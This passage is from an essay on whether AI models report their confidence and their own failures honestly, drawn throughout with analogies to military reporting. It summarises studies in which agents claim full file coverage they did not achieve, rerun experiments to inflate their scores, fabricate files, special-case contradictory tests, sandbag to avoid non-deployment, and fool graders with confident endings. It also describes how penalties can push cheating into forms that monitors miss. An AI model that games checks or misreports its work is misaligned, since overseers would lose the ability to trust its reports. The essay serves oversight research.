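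Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as one of the two best, had the worst score, 0.367. GPT-5 scored 0.141 when set to reason briefly and 0.117 at its standard setting. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always well calibrated.

Two later studies tested newer models on harder work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested the flagship models of six companies on 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. Most of the models also took a simple quiz on reading charts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and forecast its chance of solving each one.

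| Model and task | Average stated confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reading charts | 98% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, financial documents | about 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5, reading charts | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading charts | 98% | 84% |

On the chart questions alone, GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated and Claude Fable 5 looks underconfident. On the financial questions, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about the same confidence but was wrong much more often, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that difficulty affects people's calibration in the same way. A model that always states 98 percent confidence will look calibrated on any test where it gets 98 percent of the answers right.

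The financial figures come from tests in which the model received only the relevant documents. When Sánchez mixed these with irrelevant ones, the six models' accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points. He concludes that someone who has to sign off on an answer needs a "receipt", a link from each claim to the document that supports it, more than a confidence figure. His test is small, and an audit found that several of its conclusions depend on how the grading program matches answers.

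The model was even more overconfident about the conjectures. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open when it made its forecasts, it solved 9, although its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 percent every time, or the roughly 0.09 it would have got by stating 10 percent.

Part of this overconfidence comes from how Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems. They asked for conjectures that the model gave at least a 50 percent chance, which selects for problems whose difficulty the model most underestimated. An officer who volunteers only for missions he expects to succeed will look overconfident for the same reason. But such selection is also common in practice, because people often let a model choose or accept tasks based on its own forecast.

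The forecasts still contained some information. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve. Similarly, Samet's captains agreed much more on which report to believe than on how much to believe it.

None of these studies covers the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since these tests. Those models may well be better calibrated, but the chart quiz shows why a single published figure wouldn't be enough to establish that.

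### Tasks without an answer key

Scored feedback works well for models, as it does for people. RLCR gives a model the same kind of feedback that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quizzes gave their trainees, but it uses thousands of questions and changes the model directly. Both people and models get worse at stating their confidence on new kinds of questions, so developers, like armed services, should train on the tasks that the reports will cover.

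Training only for correctness made Damani and colleagues' model less calibrated on unfamiliar questions, widening its calibration gap from 40 points to 46. If a developer teaches calibration first and then trains the model for a long time on correctness alone, the second stage may therefore undo the first. The instructor who suspects that officers learn to "fake it" as they rise through the ranks has a similar worry.

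Models can also adopt the practice of stating the basis for a judgment. A model can name the tests it ran, the files it read and the assumption on which its answer most depends, and an overseer can check each of these. A second number, such as "reasoning confidence: 70%", is a poor way to state the basis because it is harder to check.

The scoring doesn't carry over easily because, unlike trivia questions, many of the tasks on which people most need honest reports have no answer key. The lieutenant's forecast about the bridge is much easier to score than a week of programming or a review of a company's contracts, where the overseer may not discover a mistake for months, if ever.

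When a person or another model does the grading, RLCR trains the model to predict the grader's judgment. Suppose reviewers approve 80 percent of a model's reports, but only 65 percent are right. The model gets the highest reward by stating 80 percent confidence, and its calibration looks perfect when measured against the reviewers' approvals. Tan and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, in which grading errors affect the model's confidence. An officer who learns which reports his commander likes can develop the same false calibration.

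One partial remedy is to check a random sample of real tasks much more thoroughly than usual. If experts examined 100 tasks on which a model had stated 90 percent confidence, and that confidence was well calibrated, the share of correct results would typically fall within about 3 points of 90 percent. A share of 75 percent would be clear evidence of overconfidence. The sample has to be random because experts who chose the tasks that were easiest to check would mostly learn how the model does on tasks of that kind.

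## Experiments on models that report their own failures

A model can be well calibrated and still give its overseer a false account of its work. An overseer who gets an accurate estimate that the code has a 90 percent chance of being correct still doesn't know that the model skipped half the tests. Researchers can check a model's account of what it did more easily than its forecasts, because the software around the model can log every command it runs.

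### How often models overstate their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing a billing service's code or vetting a collection of proofs. Every job was feasible, and the files fit within the amount of text each model could take in at once. The researchers compared the final reports with the logs, leniently counting a file as covered if the model had seen even one line unique to that file.

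Even so, the models left at least one file completely unread in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80 percent of these incomplete reviews, the report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. The table shows four of the models (some rows add up to 101 because of rounding).

| Model | Covered every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: did not mention it | Incomplete: claimed full coverage |
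|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Models that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for models that had covered every file. Models that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their readers knew that someone should look again.

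Smyth and colleagues measured these rates on large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that 80 percent of everyday reports on unfinished work are misleading. The researchers also did not try to establish intent. A false claim to have read a file may be an error, although the log that contradicts it is in the text the model is working from.

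Models can leave more out of their reports when tasks are longer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

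When they stopped making progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would look like an advance. Their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Both models also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on.

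Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. No single sentence contradicts the log, so the write-ups are harder to catch than a claim to have read an unopened file.

### Broken tools and impossible orders

Some researchers compare models with subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with a broken tool, a missing file or a file that didn't contain the answer. When they could not open the file they needed, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5 percent of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5 percent. Some models wrote a fake file and presented it as the one they had been unable to download.

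Strict output formats made this concealment more common. A model that must answer A, B, C or D has nowhere to write that the file wouldn't open, like a company commander whose form has only a box marked "complete". Adding instructions to the prompt helped only a little. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Officers told Wong and Gerras that they faked reports because nobody could meet all the requirements. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) put models in a similar position. They gave them 20 small programming tasks, each with a test that contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass every test. A model could cheat, for example, by writing code that treated the contradictory test as a special case. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 percent of its attempts,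 a Qwen model in 69 percent and a DeepSeek model in 65 percent.

These three models' reasoning identified the conflict in 95 percent of cases, but their reports clearly disclosed it in only 27 percent. A note that a human auditor would review every change made no reliable difference. But when Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling seven models to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, none of them cheated in any of 280 attempts.

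The sentence removed the conflict, so the result doesn't show that the models would be honest when a conflict remains. But the remedy is easy, and whoever sets the task can apply it without training anyone. An army could similarly tell company commanders which training to drop when there isn't time for all of it.

Disclosure also seems to be improving. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 model versions on tasks with this kind of conflict. In attempts without cheating, an automatic keyword search flagged 55 percent of reports as mentioning the conflict for versions released before July 2026, and 87 percent for later ones. But models still disclose less when they have cheated, which is when disclosure matters most. After correction for the search's errors, they mentioned the conflict in about 83 percent of reports when they had not cheated and 51 percent when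 they had.

### How confession training works

A developer could penalize false reports, but it would have to detect them first. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, which rewards a model for admitting its failures. ("Confess" here describes what the model writes, and implies no remorse.)

The model first answers a request as usual, and the training procedure scores the answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A further message then prompts the model to write a confession. In it, the model lists every instruction, stated or implied, that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer complied with each one, and lists any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

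A separate grading model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the score for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got from cheating, and it can get more by admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even where the count was wrong, which could fool a grader that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the required word counts.

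Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the method to an anonymous tip line on which offenders can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they stole. They also explain why a model that has learned to fool one grader might not fool the other. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10 percent chance of success, and a trick has a 50 percent chance of getting past the grader, training will favor the trick.

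A denial in the confession might also have a 50 percent chance of getting past the grader. But a true confession can point to the line of code that contains the trick, which the grader can easily check. If the grader accepts true confessions 90 percent of the time, telling the truth earns 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 for lying.

This argument is convincing when the model can cite evidence of a shortcut, but weaker when the shortcut leaves little trace. If the grader would accept a false denial as often as a true confession, the confession reward does not favor honesty.

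### What OpenAI found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all answers. Because that total includes answers with nothing to confess, the model failed to confess more than 4.4 percent of its actual failures.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives figures for five tests of hallucination (a model making up facts). The figures add up to only 95.3 percent.

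| Share of all answers | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Model hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Model did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model failed to confess to about 7 percent of its hallucinations (2.9 out of 42.1) and falsely confessed in about a fifth of the answers that contained none. An overseer who investigated every confession would find nothing wrong about 22 percent of the time, which is probably acceptable given that the confessions reveal most of the hallucinations. In all but one of the 12 tests, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehavior.

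The most interesting experiment used a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader into overrating its answers by stating false word counts, like those in the chef's letter. Yet its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure to meet the word limits. This supports the theory that it is easier to convince a grader with the truth than with a lie. But a wrong word count is unusually simple to confess. The researchers also did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so we can't tell how much of the improvement the reward caused.

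Almost all of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from unclear instructions or from mistakes that the model hadn't detected. Confession training can do little about either. Similarly, a lieutenant who is promised leniency still can't report an error she hasn't noticed, but she can say how sure she is of her report. Models therefore also need rewards for calibration, which means stating confidence levels that match how often they are right.

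Confession training also does not require the main answer to become more candid. The model may still report to its user that everything works and disclose the failure only when asked for a confession. This gives little protection to an overseer who never requests or reads one.

### Did the model become more honest?

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the behavior as a failure to follow an instruction, while the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure whether the behavior had occurred.

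On a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, the trained model seemed to get worse at reporting its own failures. The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. In most of the apparent reporting failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit, so an overseer would not learn its reason.

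On the other tests, the training may have made the confessions more thorough and more likely to reach a verdict without making the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training, and when the researchers examined the untrained model's missed confessions, they found no deliberate omissions there either. The model may have told few lies for the training to remove. The tests gave it a reason to misbehave in its answers, but it isn't clear that they gave it any reason to lie afterward.

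Learning the grader's tastes is a less likely explanation, because Barak and colleagues used a separate grader for the tests and told it which specific behavior to look for. The experiment with the weak grader also partly answers the objection, since the model did learn to mislead in that case. A more thorough report helps an overseer whatever caused it.

The cause still matters for predicting when the method will fail. Suppose a lieutenant starts filling in the remarks line on her SALUTE card after a course. If she used to leave it blank out of carelessness, the course may have solved the problem. If she was afraid of her commander, a few reports to a friendly instructor are little evidence that she will fill it in for her commander. To test whether training improves honesty, researchers need to start with a model that lies when questioned.

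### Teaching a model to admit false answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers and then admit them. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, making 770 short training dialogues. The model answers correctly in half of the dialogues and falsely in the other half. In every dialogue, it then truthfully answers a question about whether its previous response was true. The researchers trained the model on both the first answer and the follow-up.

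They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as tutoring a user while steering them to a suspicious link, or planning a day trip while sharing the user's location with a stranger. They instructed it to keep the goal confidential. When questioned directly afterward, the untrained model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1 percent of the time. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the goal's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none.

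Practice on school questions carried over surprisingly far, and Li and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the training data. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained the model only on admitting to false answers, and not on giving them. In another version, they used very hard questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Training it to call that answer false was correct but contradicted what the model treated as true, and this also removed most of the effect. Training it to call the answer true restored much of the effect. So the habit that carries over seems to be reporting in line with what the model treats as true, even when that is wrong.

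These results fit the suspicion about confession training, since they suggest that honesty training changes little unless the model already tends to give false answers. However, the secret goals came from written instructions, so the model could confess by repeating text it had been told to hide, which makes the experiment partly a test of disobedience. After the training, the model followed its developer-level instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li and colleagues doubt that this drop is the main explanation, but they recommend tests in which confessing doesn't break an instruction. They also warn that a model may be unable to describe a goal it picked up during training.

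The training did not stop the model from pursuing the secret goals, and it caused a more basic problem by making the model less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the original recipe on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly. The trained model got 43 percent of them wrong, while the untrained model got 9 percent wrong on a second try. A military academy might have a similar problem if it taught honesty by having cadets file false reports half the time.

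The obvious remedy was to train the model on mistakes it makes anyway. This reduced the error rate to 11 percent, but the model's honesty no longer carried over well to other situations. In one test, the researchers instructed models to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. A model trained on invented errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For a model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations, but the results supported neither.

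For now, the method is better suited to making a separate copy of a model for audits than to training the model people use. Li and colleagues had the trained copy answer questions about the untrained model's work. It revealed far more than the untrained model did, but less than when it answered questions about its own work, and a prepared cover story misled it more easily.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the model works and on when it reports, so that training the reporter can't make the working model worse. Honesty may not need a separate add-on, though. According to the paper, researchers at Anthropic found that training a model to be more honest in ordinary conversation can also improve its self-reports.

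### The grader still has to recognize a false report

This training depends on a grader, and AI graders are easily misled by confident language. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which, for example, a model told a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Five AI graders tried to tell these false successes from real ones, and their best ranking score was 0.65, where 0.50 is chance, even when they had a full description of what the model was supposed to do. They gave higher marks to conversations that ended confidently, whether or not the task was done.

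A grader like this would teach a model to write confident endings. Advani's graders and models are now old, but the text did contain detectable signs of false success, since a simple program that learned which words and phrases accompany it scored 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks.

Having a second party check the result may work better than reading. False success made up 45 percent of failures in the airline conversations and 47 percent in the retail ones, but only 3 percent in telephone support, where the simulated customer could verify the result. The telephone tasks may have differed in other ways too, so Advani treats this only as a promising lead.

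*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how penalties for detected cheating can either remove the cheating or favor forms that the monitor misses. Detected cheating falls in both cases. Rewarding honest reports that a task is impossible can help, depending partly on the size of the reward and how many of those reports the developer checks.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both the monitor's catch rate and the reward for honest reports matter. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point, and a monitor catches 30 percent of well-hidden cheating, which then earns nothing. Hidden cheating earns 0.7 points on average, so an honest report that the task is impossible has to earn more than that, say 0.75.

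But a model with a 60 percent chance of completing a feasible task now earns more points on average by calling it impossible. If the developer checks a third of these reports and gives nothing for false ones, the average reward for a false report falls from 0.75 points to 0.5, and the model does better by trying the task.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in small experiments. Models could drift into bluffing when the reward for claims that a checker could verify was too small. When that reward was too large, two programming models called about half of all correct programs buggy. A developer who rewards confessions too generously could likewise get false confessions.

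Training can also make models less likely to admit what they do. In *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave models hidden behaviors and trained them not to admit these when asked, which reduced how often they confessed. Training meant to make models more honest may also fall short. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94 percent of the file reviews they left incomplete. This doesn't prove that the training was useless, because there was no untrained version for comparison and the file reviews, unlike the training tasks, were possible to complete. It does suggest that a model trained to admit when a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it left a feasible task unfinished.

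### Would the separate reward work for officers?

Under OpenAI's scheme, the commander who has trained 85 of his 100 soldiers would report 100 to brigade and take the credit, then receive more credit for telling a second office that the true figure was 85. Brigade could not tolerate this for long, since it would be planning on the wrong number and rewarding the lie, but a developer can tolerate it during training because one purpose of the confession is to reveal which tasks the main grader scores wrongly.

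The scheme removes the penalty that distorts many military reports, and in one respect it does so more reliably than an army could. An officer has to believe that an admission won't be held against him, and one public rebuke can destroy that belief. The scheme doesn't depend on trust, because the training procedure leaves the confession out of the score for the answer.

But the developer can reintroduce a penalty for confessing without noticing. Suppose it trains several versions of a model and releases the one that confesses to the least misbehavior. That version may have behaved best, or it may have concealed the most. The developer also penalizes confessing if it uses confessions to find cheating in the main answer and then penalizes that cheating, because a model that cheats without confessing avoids the penalty. A commander who promised not to punish admissions but promoted whoever made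 the fewest would have the same problem.

A model also lacks some of the things that keep officers honest. It has no career to protect, which removes one motive for lying, but it has taken no oath and has no sergeant who knows what really happened. Many officers tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Any tendency a model has to do the same must come from its training, and the confession reward doesn't strengthen that tendency where the grader can't tell truth from falsehood.

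### Do models have a dissent channel?

A confession differs from dissent because the model reports its own error, whereas a diplomat who uses the State Department's Dissent Channel argues that her superiors are wrong. The confession also goes to the developer, who designed the training and chose the grader. The model has no equivalent of the ombuds, whom an analyst can approach when her own agency is the problem.

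Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what they ask about but not to things they didn't know to ask about. The model's written reasoning can reveal those things, so they regard confessions and reasoning as complementary. Giving an AI monitor the confessions, either with the reasoning or instead of it, improved results in some tests and worsened them in many others.

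In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) train models to call a reporting tool on their own initiative. This is closer to a reporting channel, but the tool is still for reporting the model's own misconduct.

The last part of OpenAI's confession form, where the model lists uncertainties and conflicts, is the closest thing to dissent. The model could write there that a test contradicts the specification and is probably wrong. Most of the cheating models in Ozer and Nti's experiment recognized this but failed to report it clearly. OpenAI's grader rewards a model for covering such points, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone must answer them, whereas a diplomat's dissent must get a reply.

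A real counterpart would let a model object to an instruction before acting on it, and would send the objection to someone other than the instruction's author. Researchers could test this with tasks like Ozer and Nti's by planting an error in the instructions, then counting how often the model objected and how often anyone corrected the error.
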